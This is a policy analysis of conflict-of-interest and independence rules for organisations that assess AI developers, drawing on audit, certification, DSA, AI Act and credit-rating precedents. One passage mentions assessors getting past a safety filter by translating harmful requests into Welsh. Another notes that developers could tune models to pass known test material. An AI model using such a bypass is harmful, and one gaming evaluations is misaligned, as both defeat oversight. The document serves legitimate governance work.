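Without the rule about shorter audits, a certifier could charge for a three-day "pre-audit", then cut three days from the certification audit because it already knew the client. Part of the assessment would then take place outside the rules that govern assessments.

The ban on internal audits exists because ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to audit itself, and the certifier must judge whether it does so properly. A certifier that had done the internal audit would be judging its own work. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that a certifier may not avoid the ban by calling the activity an inspection, an assessment or something similar. This rule is important for AI because the names of services are not settled, and one body's "gap analysis" may be another's "maturity review" or "red-team exercise" (a test in which experts attack a system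 to find its weaknesses). To apply the rule, a body can ignore the title of the contract and look at what its staff did, what standard they compared the client with, and whether the client's managers relied on the result. If staff checked the client's controls against ISO/IEC 42001 and reported the failures to its managers, they did an internal audit.

### Services that disqualify a platform auditor

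The fullest list of risky technical services is in recital 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains detailed rules for audits under the DSA. A recital explains a law and does not itself impose duties, and this one offers examples, not a complete list. It tells platforms to look for earlier services linked to any system, software or process involved in the matters under audit, such as:

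- consultancy on the assessment of performance, governance or software;
- training;
- development or maintenance of systems;
- content moderation as a subcontractor;
- advice on internal controls, or development of them;
- assessments of the platform's compliance for its own internal purposes, even if these were only one-off tests of its moderation systems.

The recital expressly exempts firms that have performed the platform's statutory financial audit. A financial audit is an independent examination and does not create a moderation system that the firm would later have to assess. The exemption also keeps the large accounting firms in the market.

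Including one-off tests, as recital 8 does, would be hard on AI evaluators if a regulator copied it. Developers often hire outside specialists to test a model privately before release, and few organisations can do this well. A specialist that had privately tested a model's resistance to misuse could then be unable to audit the same safeguards for the public. The rule makes sense where the developer relied on the private test, because a public finding that the safeguards fail would also show that the specialist had missed something. It makes less sense where the specialist reported the failure the first time. An assessment body could allow private tests subject to independence safeguards, and forbid them only where the developer cites the results as evidence that the model's safeguards work.

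The DSA rules also require a platform to verify, before choosing an auditor, that the auditor meets the independence conditions. The European Commission expects the platform to examine the auditor's contracts with connected companies as well as those with the platform itself. Organisations that share an audit may pool their expertise, but each of them, including subcontractors, must be independent. The client knows its own contracts best but may prefer a friendly auditor, so the auditor should make the same check from its own records.

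### Auditors of listed companies

Section 201 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act combines a list of prohibited services with a system of approval for the rest. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*. An accounting firm may not provide the listed services to a company while it audits that company's accounts. Most of them have a rough equivalent in AI:

| Prohibited service | Nearest service for an AI developer |
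|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and related services | Writing the safety records that the assessors will check |
| Design and implementation of financial information systems | Building the developer's testing or monitoring systems |
| Appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions; actuarial services | Producing the risk estimates behind a release decision |
| Outsourced internal audit | Running the developer's internal audits |
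| Management functions or human resources | Supplying a temporary head of safety, or recruiting one |
| Broking, investment advice or investment banking | Helping the developer to raise money |
| Legal services and unrelated expert services | Arguing the developer's case before a regulator |

The body that oversees American auditors can add other services to the banned list by regulation. The restatement study gives little support to the bans on system design and internal audit, but most of the listed services would leave the auditor checking its own work. The exceptions are investment services and legal work, which are more likely to make the auditor the client's ally.

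The firm may sell other services, including tax advice, only if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. Committee members must sit on the client's board and may not take consulting fees from the client. The client must tell investors about the approval. An exception waives advance approval for services worth up to 5% of everything the client pays its auditor that year, provided that the client did not recognise at the outset that these were non-audit services and the committee approves them before the audit ends. The exception does not cover prohibited services.

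A body that assesses AI developers could copy the approval system by requiring consent from the developer's board rather than from the safety team that wants the advice. Many developers are private companies with no independent audit committee, so approval would be a weak safeguard for them. The Act's sanction is easier to copy. Under another section of the U.S. Code, a firm that provides a prohibited service to a company may not lawfully issue that company's audit report, and so loses the audit.

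The list in the Act has not changed, and only Congress can remove services from it, but regulators are reviewing some related rules. The Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders* describes a plan by the SEC's chief accountant to update staff guidance, align the oversight board's standards with the SEC's and possibly revisit the SEC's own independence rules. The SEC will not propose a new rule before 2027.

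### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes independence duties on notified bodies, the organisations that European governments designate to check certain high-risk AI systems. These systems include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Of the other high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body, so a developer of general-purpose models may never deal with one.

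The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* shows the text as of 27 July 2026, after amendments that did not change this article. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the company's competitors. The last condition is unusual. An assessor that is harsh on a developer because it works for a rival is as biased as a lenient one, but the ISO consultancy clauses do not cover this risk.

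The body, its top management and its assessment staff may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. This ban is nearly total because it is not limited to clients' systems, though the article makes an exception for assessed systems that the body needs for its own operations. The article also forbids any activity, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with the body's independence in the work for which it is notified. This most naturally means that a body notified for biometric systems may not advise anyone on them, but might advise a bank on an AI system outside its notified field. The wording leaves room for argument, and a cautious body would treat advice on any high-risk system as forbidden.

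These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, when the part of the Act that contains Article 31 took effect, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The requirements that notified bodies will check start later, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

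The same amendments allow notified bodies for some other products to assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act. An authority must already have checked that they meet the requirements of Article 31 on independence, outside activities, professional integrity and internal competence, and they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. A medical-device certifier that also sells AI consultancy therefore has to deal with that conflict of interest before it uses this route.

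### Readiness checks, training and suggestions

A readiness check can be harmless or forbidden, depending on what the client receives. "You have no procedure for reporting incidents, so an audit now would fail" is a finding about readiness, but a draft procedure or a ranked list of fixes is consultancy. The price can also help to distinguish the two. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The invented developer paid $0.9 million just to prepare, which is far too much for a check on scope and timing. According to Schellman, AIUC finds gaps and then helps the client to close them. ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid this work if it applied to AIUC-1, but it does not.

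Under ISO/IEC 42006, training sold to an assessed organisation must be open to the public, and its content must be generic and publicly available. A course tailored to one developer meets neither condition. An open course can also fail in practice, for example if one developer buys every seat and the lecturer spends the session on its internal controls. If a course explains how an AI assessor's own tests work, a developer that learns the test questions can prepare its model for them, even if every customer gets the same material. A body should therefore keep unpublished test material out of its courses.

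Experts disagree about whether assessors should suggest improvements, which makes this service harder to rule on. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certifier to point out an opportunity for improvement but not to recommend a specific solution. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include recommendations for fixing the problems it describes. There is a good case for their view in AI safety, because an assessor who has just broken a developer's safeguards may know better than anyone how to repair them, and withholding that advice could leave the public exposed for longer. However, the assessor will later have to judge the repair it recommended.

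A workable compromise is for assessors to describe the failure in full and state what a repair must achieve, but leave the design of the repair to the developer. Suppose assessors get past a filter by translating harmful requests into Welsh. They can explain the attack, supply the examples and say that the filter must work equally well in every language the model supports. They should not choose a translation tool or write the new filter. If an emergency makes specific advice necessary, someone else should test the repair. The assessors should not charge for the advice, because payment would give them a reason to find faults.

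### Selling software of the kind under assessment

None of the ISO/IEC 42006 examples deals directly with a certifier that sells software, although the ban on recommending specific products would cover most sales conversations. The invented body earns $2 million a year from monitoring software, so it needs its own rule on software sales.

If the developer uses software supplied by the body as a safeguard, the body cannot credibly assess that safeguard. Recital 8 lists both development and maintenance of systems, so a one-off sale and a continuing support contract would raise the same objection. If the developer depends on the software to detect dangerous behaviour, leaving it out of the assessment is a poor solution, because the report would omit one of the main things readers need to know.

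Selling monitoring software to other companies can also create a conflict. If the developer uses a rival's software, the assessors help their own employer whenever they find that software inadequate. They may also be lenient with a developer that is considering switching to their employer's product. The body can reduce these risks by promising not to sell monitoring software to the developer for a set period after the assessment, and by having an outside expert review any finding about a competing product. If the developer itself sells monitoring software, it competes with the body, and the body should decline the assessment. Article 31 of the AI Act would probably require a notified body to do the same.

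Selling testing software needs particular care. An assessor may want to sell developers the tool it uses to assess them, so that they can find problems early. This may make products safer, but a developer could also adjust its model until it passes those tests and no others. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, retain or train on an auditor's test material without consent. A body that sells such a tool should keep a separate, secret set of tests for assessments and should not treat a good score on the commercial version as evidence.

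### Limits on income from one client

A client can put pressure on an assessor even if it buys only permitted services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to evaluate its sources of income and demonstrate that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but the clause gives no figure. Brundage and colleagues report that rules elsewhere typically use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They advise AI auditors not to depend on any one client for so much income that people could reasonably see it as a threat to independence.

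The invented developer provides 12% of the body's income, which is above the 10% benchmark but below the 15% one. Selling it an assessment as well would raise that share to 14.6% if the fee were $300,000, and to 17% if the fee were $600,000. The share would exceed 15% at any fee above about $353,000. If the body instead stopped selling the developer anything else, and its other income stayed the same, a $600,000 assessment would make up 6.4% of its income. That is below both benchmarks, so in this case a ban on the other services would also solve the problem of dependence.

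That will not work for every body, because so few companies develop the most advanced AI. A body with equally valuable clients needs at least eleven to keep each below 10% of its income, and at least seven to keep each below 15%. METR's pilot assessment involved four developers. A commercial assessor with only four equally valuable clients would get 25% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest for this reason that AI may need a higher threshold, though they do not propose a number. A strict limit might force the most specialised assessors to turn away the developers that most need assessment.

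A percentage limit also favours bodies with more side businesses. A $1 million assessment is 10% of the example body's current income, but it would be 25% of the income of a body that earned $4 million from assessments and sold nothing else. The second body appears more dependent on its client, although it has no consultancy business to protect and would never have to review its own advice.

But an assessor with few potential clients is no less afraid of losing one, and a body that earns 25% of its income from one developer has more to lose than one that earns 12%. The best case for a higher threshold therefore covers only assessment fees. A specialist might accept up to 25% of its income from a developer that buys only assessments, with an outside review of its conclusions once the share passes 10%. A body that also sells the developer other services would have to keep its total income from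 that developer below 10%. The invented body would fail that test because it already earns 12% from the developer before charging for the assessment.

The body should also apply the limit to each of its business units. The developer's share was 12% overall, but its $0.9 million was 30% of the body's consultancy income, so the head of that unit would feel the loss far more. Payments from the developer's parent and subsidiaries should count towards the total, or a developer could stay under any threshold by spreading its contracts across several companies.

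## Setting a bar period and applying it

A ban on selling consultancy to an assessed organisation achieves little if the body can finish the consultancy just before the assessment begins, or sell it as soon as the report is out. A look-back bar therefore forbids an assessment for a set time after certain sales, and a look-forward bar forbids those sales for a set time after the assessment. Cooling-off periods apply the same idea to people who change jobs.

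### Choices that define a bar

A policy that says only "12 months" leaves most disputes unresolved. The body first has to decide when the period starts, which could be the day the contract expires, the last day anyone worked on it or the day of the final payment. Suppose a body's consultancy contract expired on 31 March 2026, but one of its consultants kept answering the developer's questions until 15 May. Counting from the expiry date would let the body start assessing the developer about six weeks sooner than counting from the last day of work. A careful policy counts from whichever event came last.

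A bar period also needs a clear definition of when the assessment begins, which could be the signing of the agreement, the first request for documents or the first test. The earliest of these is the safer choice, because assessors who have planned the work and read the documents have already begun to form a view.

The body can reuse its list of forbidden services to decide which sales trigger the bar period. It also has to decide which companies count, both on the developer's side (parents and subsidiaries) and on its own, and whether the bar also applies to individuals. Finally, it has to set how long the bar lasts and whether it restricts sales after an assessment as well as assessments after a sale.

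### Twelve months each way for platform auditors

Article 37(3) of the Digital Services Act settles more of these choices than most rules. The text appears in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, a page from a compliance firm. An organisation that audits a very large platform or search engine:

- must not have provided non-audit services related to the matters audited, to the platform or any legal person connected to it, in the 12 months before the audit begins;
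- must have committed itself not to provide such services in the 12 months after the audit ends;
- must not have carried out these audits for the platform for more than 10 consecutive years;
- must not charge a contingent fee.

The platform must commission an audit at least once a year, so the forward period after one audit runs into the look-back period before the next. An auditor that the platform reappoints every year therefore cannot sell it related services until 12 months after the final audit. The two bars matter separately only at the start and end of the relationship.

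The forward bar relies on a promise, because a platform choosing an auditor can check past contracts but not future ones. The European Commission's detailed rules therefore require platforms to write the independence conditions into the audit contract.

The 10-year cap addresses familiarity, which can grow even if the auditor sells nothing else. It counts only audits under the DSA, so decades spent auditing a platform's accounts do not count towards it. The first platforms came under these duties in August 2023, so no auditor can reach the cap before 2033. Article 37 does not say how long the auditor must then stay away. Regulation (EU) No 537/2014, which governs the audits of banks, insurers and listed companies, also normally sets a 10-year limit but adds a four-year break. An AI assurance body that copies Article 37 should copy this break as well, because otherwise it could return to a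 client after skipping a single year.

A waiting period cannot remove the conflict of interest created by a contingent fee, because the assessor has a stake in the result while doing the work. The ban on contingent fees should also cover fees that depend on the result indirectly. For example, if a body sells consultancy with the promise of a refund to any developer that later fails its assessment, and also carries out that assessment, it loses money by failing the developer, even though the assessment fee is fixed.

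### Two years for certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, contains three waiting periods of at least two years. NABCB's checklist gives the wording.

| Clause | Earlier work | Start of the two years | What the certifier should not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.6 | Internal audits by the certifier | Completion of the audits | Certify that management system |
| 5.2.7 | Consultancy by a body that has a relationship with the certifier | End of the consultancy | Certify that management system |
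| 5.2.10 | Consultancy for the client by a person whom the certifier now wants to use | End of the consultancy | Use that person in certifying the client |

Each clause calls the wait "a recognized mitigation" of the threat. Waiting two years is therefore an accepted way to reduce the risk, but a certifier may propose another and must still judge the risk that remains. European Accreditation's *Question 37.13 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019) quotes a 2018 clarification from ISO that confirms this reading. ISO accepted that a certifier could go on certifying the consulting clients of a freelance auditor if it kept that auditor out of every part of its work for them.

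The two-year periods do not lift the permanent, total ban on consultancy in clause 5.2.5. A certifier that sold such consultancy in 2024 broke the rule, even if it then waited until 2026 to certify the client. The two-year period in clause 5.2.7 applies when the seller was another body, such as a parent or sister company that the certifier does not control. Clause 5.2.6 similarly bans a certifier from carrying out internal audits for its certified clients. Its two-year period matters when a certifier has audited a company that was not a client at the time and the company later applies for a certificate.

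### Dates for the invented developer

The invented body's readiness consultancy ended on 31 March 2026 and its custom training on 30 June 2026. The first day on which an assessment could begin depends on the formula and on whether the training counts:

| Formula | Counting only the consultancy | Counting the training as well |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, from the DSA | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
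| Two years, from ISO/IEC 17021-1 | 1 April 2028 | 1 July 2028 |

The training should count as a related service if the assessment covers staff competence. Suppose the body follows the DSA formula and its assessment runs from 1 July to 30 September 2027. It may not sell related services to the developer until after 30 September 2028. If the assessors return on 31 January 2028 to check a repair, a strict body would treat that visit as part of the assessment and extend the bar to 31 January 2029.

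Even without the extra visit, the body sells the developer nothing related for 27 months. If the developer would otherwise have gone on spending $1.2 million a year, the body gives up about $2.7 million, while the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would bring in $300,000 to $600,000. A body that thought only of money would keep the developer as a consultancy client and leave the assessment to another organisation. That is acceptable, because the developer's advisers and assessors would then be separate. But the gap also shows how much a body could gain by getting round the bar.

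Waiting two years would help only if a related company outside the body's control had sold the services. The invented body sold them itself, so if it were an accredited certifier of management systems, the readiness consultancy would have breached clause 5.2.5, and waiting until 2028 would not remedy the breach. If a sister company had sold the consultancy instead, the earliest date under clause 5.2.7 would be 1 April 2028. A course built around the developer's own procedures would probably also count as consultancy and move the date to 1 July.

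### Counting from the period under examination

Rules for financial auditors mostly require the auditor to be independent throughout the period the accounts cover, rather than for a fixed number of months before the work starts.

In the United States, a company that goes public usually has to file audited accounts for two or three past years. The SEC used to require the auditor of an American company to have met the SEC's independence rules in all of those years. Since a 2020 amendment, the SEC's rules reach back only to the first day of the last full financial year before the company first files, provided that the auditor met the other applicable standards in the earlier years. If a company whose financial year matches the calendar year first files in October 2027, the SEC's rules apply from 1 January 2026. Its auditor could still sign the audit report after selling the company something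 in 2025 that the profession's rules allowed but the SEC's did not.

The EU's Regulation No 537/2014 forbids the auditor to provide certain services from the start of the audited period until it issues the audit report. The ban also covers the previous financial year for designing or implementing financial technology systems, or internal control or risk management procedures for financial information. The longer bar makes sense for this work because a control that consultants design in December is still operating in January.

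Readiness consultancy for an AI developer closely resembles this work. The invented body's consultancy ended in 2026, so under the EU formula the first year it could audit would be 2028, which starts 21 months after the consultancy ended. If the consultancy had ended on 31 December 2025, the body could have audited 2027, after a gap of 12 months. Ending one day later would have made the gap 24 months. A bar period set as a fixed number of months avoids such jumps.

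The DSA formula still has a weakness when an assessment looks far back, because the 12-month bar can expire even if the body provided services during the period under examination. Suppose the invented body begins an assessment on 1 July 2027, as the bar allows, and has to report on how the developer has handled incidents since 1 January 2026. The body's consultants were preparing the developer's policies and controls for the first three months of that period, and its trainers stayed until June. The body should therefore check both that at least 12 months have passed since the last relevant service and that no such service falls within the period the assessment covers. In this example, it would have to limit its report to events after 30 June 2026 or decline the work.

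### People who change sides

A person can carry a conflict of interest from one employer to another even if the two organisations have never done business with each other. Clause 5.2.10 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore applies to individuals, including those who acted as managers. European Accreditation was asked about certifiers whose contracted auditors were also permanent employees of a certified company, often as its quality or environmental manager. It said the certifier could keep certifying the company but had to appoint a different auditor. By the same logic, an engineer who ran a developer's safety testing until 31 December 2026 and then joined an assurance body could not help assess that developer until 1 January 2029, but colleagues could do so straight away.

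Two years is a long time in a field with so few specialists. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, but do not propose a length. They accept that a long period could be "prohibitively restrictive". In that case, they suggest that people who have recently left an AI company could work on a larger audit as subcontractors with a very specific technical remit, but not lead it. The auditors should justify any such departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.

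ISO's 2018 clarification is stricter. It does not allow consultants to help audit their own clients, even if a second auditor always accompanies them. It makes an exception only where a certifier cannot avoid using such a consultant, for instance in highly specialised fields with extremely few qualified auditors, and only after a detailed evaluation of the risks. Advanced AI assessment is such a field today, but the exception will be harder to defend as more people learn to do the work.

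The arrangement is credible only if the remit is narrow. The former head of safety testing could explain how the developer's logs are organised or help to reproduce a test. They should not judge a system they built or supervised, score results or draft conclusions, and another specialist should repeat a sample of their work. Brundage and colleagues point out that, under any conflict-of-interest rule, a lead auditor could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. A signature makes someone answerable, but the body should also record who wrote each finding.

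Shares need a separate rule because the financial interest lasts as long as the person holds them. An expert who left a developer three years ago with $2 million of its shares has passed any likely cooling-off period, yet has more to lose from a harsh report than someone who left last month with none. Brundage and colleagues would not let lead auditors hold direct equity in the company they audit, and would have everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. They acknowledge that former employees of private companies may struggle to sell their shares at short notice.

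Assessors also leave to join the companies they have assessed. A body cannot easily stop them, especially in California, where several of the largest AI developers are based and most non-compete agreements are unenforceable. US law on company audits restricts the accounting firm instead. The firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another officer of similar standing worked for the firm and took part in auditing the company during the year before the current audit began. An AI assurance body could adopt the same rule for former assessors who become a developer's head of safety.

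Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, when an analyst at a credit rating agency joins a company whose credit they helped to rate within roughly the previous year, the agency must review whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if necessary. The duty also covers analysts who join the issuer, underwriter or sponsor of a security they rated. If the agency finds that a conflict influenced the rating, SEC rules require it to publish a revised or reaffirmed rating, or to place the rating on watch if it has not done so within 15 days.

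This method would suit AI assessment well. If the invented body's lead assessor finished the report on 30 September 2027 and joined the developer on 1 March 2028, a second team would compare the drafts, repeat some of the tests and reconsider the closest judgements. The body would then tell readers whether the conclusion stood. It would have an interest in upholding its conclusion, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the body. The review would also come too late for anyone who had already relied on the report. A body can reduce that risk by requiring assessors to report any job discussion with a developer at once and to stop work on that developer's assessment.

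### The SEC's review of its rules

American audit rules are a common model for AI proposals, but the SEC's review may change some of them. The SEC will not propose any new rule before 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said the board overseeing auditors of listed companies could revise or rescind independence rules it had adopted as a temporary measure more than two decades earlier. "They don't need their own rules," he said. In June he denied at a conference that the SEC wanted weaker standards, according to Thomson Reuters.

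The first step is to update the staff's answers to common questions. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), which contains the existing answers, was last updated in June 2019 and states that they are not rules. New answers could change how firms apply the look-back for companies going public, but not its length.

Critics expect the review to end in looser rules. The newsletter The Dig, in a 2026 article also called *Auditor Independence*, points out that Hohl and the chair of the audit oversight board are former EY partners. It argues that the big firms mainly want more freedom to sell tax services to audit clients. The oversight board's rules forbid auditors to charge those clients contingent fees for tax services, and The Dig says it is unclear whether firms could do so again if the board dropped its rules. Hohl complains that some of the board's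 rules directly conflict with newer ones. He may be right, but regulators could fix the conflicting rules and keep the others.

One of the problems behind the review directly concerns AI assessors. According to The Dig, the largest audit firms have signed alliances with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to market those companies' software to advisory and tax clients. A firm in such an alliance may depend on the developer's success even if it sells the developer nothing. A bar that counts only services sold to the developer would miss this, so an assurance body should also count joint marketing agreements, referral fees and resale contracts, and start the bar period when the last of them ends.

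### Ways around a bar

Some consultants work alone and also audit for a certifier, and the rules treat them differently depending on whether they consult through their own company or in their own name. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017) concludes that an individual with their own consultancy company is a "body", so the certifier must wait two years or use an equivalent safeguard. ISO clarified the following year that a freelancer is an individual, not a body, so only that person must stay off the audit. Suppose a freelance auditor advised a developer until 31 March 2026. The certifier should wait until 1 April 2028 or find an equivalent safeguard if the contract was with the auditor's company, but could send a different auditor on 1 April 2026 if it was in the auditor's own name.

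An AI assurance body should ignore the legal form of its relationship with a freelancer, but it cannot treat every freelancer as part of itself. If it has 20 freelancers who each advise five developers, it could lose up to 100 potential clients. It would be more practical to bar the whole body from assessing a client if the freelancer who advised that client does most of their assessment work for the body or introduced the client, and otherwise to bar only the freelancer.

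The body also needs to know which organisations its freelancers are advising. European Accreditation's *Question 33.15 Consultancy* (2017) describes a certifier whose auditor carried out a company's annual surveillance audit. At the time, another of the certifier's external auditors was advising the same company on the next edition of the standard. European Accreditation did not rule on the case. It replied that certifiers should not outsource audits to one-person consultancies, but may contract individuals directly if earlier relationships do not compromise impartiality. The certifier would have found the overlap if it had kept a register of every freelancer's current clients and checked it before each assessment.

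Affiliates can also be used to avoid a bar period, and the two main models leave opposite gaps. Article 37 covers services to any legal person connected to the platform, so a platform cannot hide consultancy by having a subsidiary buy it. But the 12-month bar mentions only services from the auditing organisation, and many audit firms belong to international networks of legally separate companies. The bar might not cover a sister firm's consultancy, though the general duty to have no conflicts of interest could still apply. Clause 5.2.7 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers companies related to the certifier but, on the client's side, refers only to "a client". An AI assurance body can close both gaps by counting any service that a company in its own group or network provides to a company in the developer's group or network.

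A consultancy and a certifier can help each other win business even without common ownership. Clause 5.2.9 forbids a certifier from marketing its work as linked with a consultancy's, or suggesting that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant. If a consultant makes such a claim about the certifier, the certifier must have it corrected.

A contract may formally end while the consultants still have access to the developer's systems, owe it prepaid hours or are waiting for a bonus. Software is the hardest case, because a developer that bought a permanent licence in 2026 may still rely on the product in 2029. A useful rule is to start the bar period only when neither side can still demand anything from the other.

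The look-forward bar also has a loophole, because Article 37 requires the auditor not to "provide" services for 12 months but does not mention negotiating or signing contracts. A firm could finish an audit on 30 September 2027, sign a $1 million consultancy contract a week later and start work on 1 October 2028. It would comply with the wording, even though it may have expected the contract throughout the audit. An assurance body should therefore forbid its staff from proposing, discussing or accepting related work from the start of the assessment until the forward period ends.

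### Whether 12 or 24 months is long enough

Neither Article 37 nor ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives a reason for its number. The fee studies described earlier compare companies by how much they bought from their auditors, not how long ago, so they cannot show when any bias fades. Causholli and colleagues found a link between lenient audits and the next year's fees, which supports a look-forward bar of at least a year. A sale in the thirteenth month could still do harm, since an auditor who expects the same contract slightly later has almost the same motive to be lenient. If bodies published the dates of their sales and assessments, researchers could test the lengths directly by comparing assessments that began 13 to 18 months after the last sale with those that began 25 to 30 months after it.

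Without such evidence, a body has to reason from the threats. Time weakens a self-interest threat once the income has stopped and nobody expects more. It also weakens a familiarity threat, though friendships can outlast a contract by years. It does not reduce a self-review threat while the developer is still using the body's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing governance and incident response in depth only once or twice a year, because they change slowly, and monitoring a model's behaviour continuously, because it changes fast. Twelve months may therefore be ample after advice on a content filter that the developer has since replaced, while 24 months may be too short after advice on an incident procedure that is still in force.

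Requiring somebody else to assess the work first would be better than barring a body for as long as any work it advised on remains in use. Developers rarely rewrite everything, so that bar could be permanent. The DSA's 12-month bar normally ensures that another firm goes first, because platforms need an audit every year and the former consultant can't carry out the next one. AI developers that commission assessments voluntarily may go two years without one, so the former consultant could be the first outsider to examine its own advice.

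Longer bars also leave fewer assessors available. If eight bodies can assess a developer, and it takes advice from two different ones each year, a 12-month bar leaves about six free to assess it and a 24-month bar leaves about four. While the pool is this small, a body that assesses AI developers would do better to require both a 12-month wait and one full assessment by an unconnected body than a 24-month wait alone. The invented body could then begin on 1 July 2027 only if an unconnected body had already examined the policies and controls that its consultants helped to prepare.

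## Separating assessors from sales staff

Under bans and waiting periods, an assurance body may still sell open courses, software for other companies and the assessments themselves. A walled function separates its assessors from the staff who bring in that income. This can shield assessors from pressure, but it does not prevent self-review. Even if the invented body's assessors never met its consultants, they would still be judging their own employer's advice. A wall is therefore best used alongside the ban on such work, because it is a poor substitute for it.

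### What a wall consists of

Assessors should report to a head of assessment who has no sales duties and can take a dispute straight to the board. In a small body, assessment and sales usually both report to the chief executive, which is tolerable if the chief executive stays out of individual assessments. The separation has failed if the head of consultancy writes the assessors' appraisals, or if the executive who manages a $1.2 million client also decides whether that client's lead assessor is promoted.

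Assessors should not find clients, quote fees or negotiate contracts. But they must decide how much work an assessment needs, because sales staff who never comment on findings can still weaken an assessment by selling too little time for it. If the assessors estimate 40 days and a salesperson wins the contract by offering 25, the team will have to drop tests. Assessors should be able to refuse a contract that gives them too little time.

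Tying an assessor's bonus to a sales target clearly fails to separate assessment from sales, and tying it to company-wide profit has a similar effect. Suppose a lead assessor at the invented body receives 2% of its profit, and the developer's $1.2 million of contracts earn a 25% margin. Losing those contracts would cut the body's profit by $300,000 and the assessor's pay by $6,000. Basing the bonus only on profit from assessments would remove the motive to protect those contracts, but the assessor would still want to keep the assessment fee. It is safer to base bonuses on the quality of the work, as judged by someone who re-examines a sample of it.

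Sharing client information can cause problems whether it passes from assessors to sales staff or the other way. Sales staff who see draft findings can use them as leads, for example by offering a developer monitoring software the week before it learns that its own has failed. Assessors who see sales records learn which clients their employer would lose the most money by upsetting. A shared customer database creates both problems if it shows a client's assessment file alongside the value of its next consultancy contract. Applying the bans and waiting periods still requires comparing the two sets of records, so a compliance officer who neither sells nor assesses should hold both.

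A named assessor who did or supervised the work should sign the conclusion. If the signatory is an account manager, or a senior figure who has read only the summary, nobody who knows the evidence is accountable for it.

It is harder to decide who may overrule the assessors, because they make mistakes and clients should be able to point them out. A technical panel with no commercial members could be allowed to change a conclusion if it records its reasons, but the chief executive and the sales director would not be. Even an honest panel will make the body's assessments more lenient if it reviews only findings that clients dispute, because clients rarely complain that a finding is too favourable. The panel should therefore also review a random sample of undisputed findings.

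### Credit ratings and Rule 17g-5

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. When SEC staff examined how the three largest agencies had rated securities linked to subprime mortgages, they found signs that analysts had joined discussions about fees and that employees who won business had passed on commercial concerns to the people who wrote the rating criteria. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the SEC to prevent sales and marketing considerations from influencing ratings, and the SEC adopted Rule 17g-5(c)(8) in August 2014 to do this.

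The rule covers anyone at an agency who helps to determine or monitor a rating, or to develop or approve the method behind it. The agency may not issue or maintain the rating if such a person also takes part in selling or marketing the products of the agency or an affiliate, or is influenced by sales or marketing considerations. An older paragraph of the rule already barred analysts from negotiating, discussing or arranging the fee for a rating.

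The SEC interprets selling so broadly that an analyst who tells a borrower about the cost of a rating has taken part in sales. Analysts may discuss their analysis with paying clients, or present it at a conference attended by potential clients, as long as they do not promote the rating agency's services. If a borrower will agree to only one meeting, the rating agency can bring both teams, provided the analysts stay out of the commercial part and the sales staff stay out of the analytical part. A manager with sales duties who pressures an analyst can break the rule even if the analyst ignores the pressure.

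Some agencies wanted the SEC to require only procedures for managing the conflict, or to apply the ban only where sales considerations had influenced a rating. Michael Piwowar, a commissioner who voted against the requirements, thought the ban was too broad, according to Treasury & Risk's *Credit Raters Face New SEC Rules* (2014). His objection is stronger against the part of the rule about influence, because an agency can keep analysts out of sales meetings but cannot be sure what affects their thinking. For the same reason, however, a ban that required proof of influence would be very hard to enforce.

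Small agencies can apply for an exemption, which the SEC decides case by case and may make conditional. One commenter on the draft rule argued that an agency too small to separate rating from marketing should not qualify for registration. That approach would exclude many specialist AI assessors, so a regulator of AI assessment would do better to grant conditional exemptions. For example, it could let the same staff at a six-person body conduct and sell assessments if an outside expert reviewed every conclusion.

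### What the SEC found

In May 2020, Morningstar Credit Ratings agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying the findings. King & Spalding's *Morningstar's SEC Settlement Underscores Importance of Avoiding Conflicts of Interest* identifies this as the first case against a rating agency under the rule separating credit analysis from sales. The SEC (2020) found that from mid-2015 to September 2016, Morningstar's head of business development told analysts to identify potential clients and pursue them through calls, meetings and offers of indicative ratings. One analyst wrote a commentary aimed at a particular company and sent it there to win its business, and the company later hired Morningstar.

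Morningstar had hardly any separation between its analysts and sales staff. S&P Global Ratings did separate them, under the oversight of its compliance department, but the separation still failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) describes S&P's 2017 rating of a set of bonds backed by large home loans. It was the first such deal S&P had rated in more than two years, and a salesperson called it a "big win".

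S&P's analysts first calculated that the deal needed a loss-protection floor of 0.60% for AAA, the top rating. The deal offered 0.65%. On 4 August they discovered a mistake and raised the requirement to 0.75%. The issuer threatened to drop S&P from the deal and end the relationship. On 7 August the analysts told the issuer that the deal qualified after all. They withdrew that assurance the next day and then faced the threat of a lawsuit.

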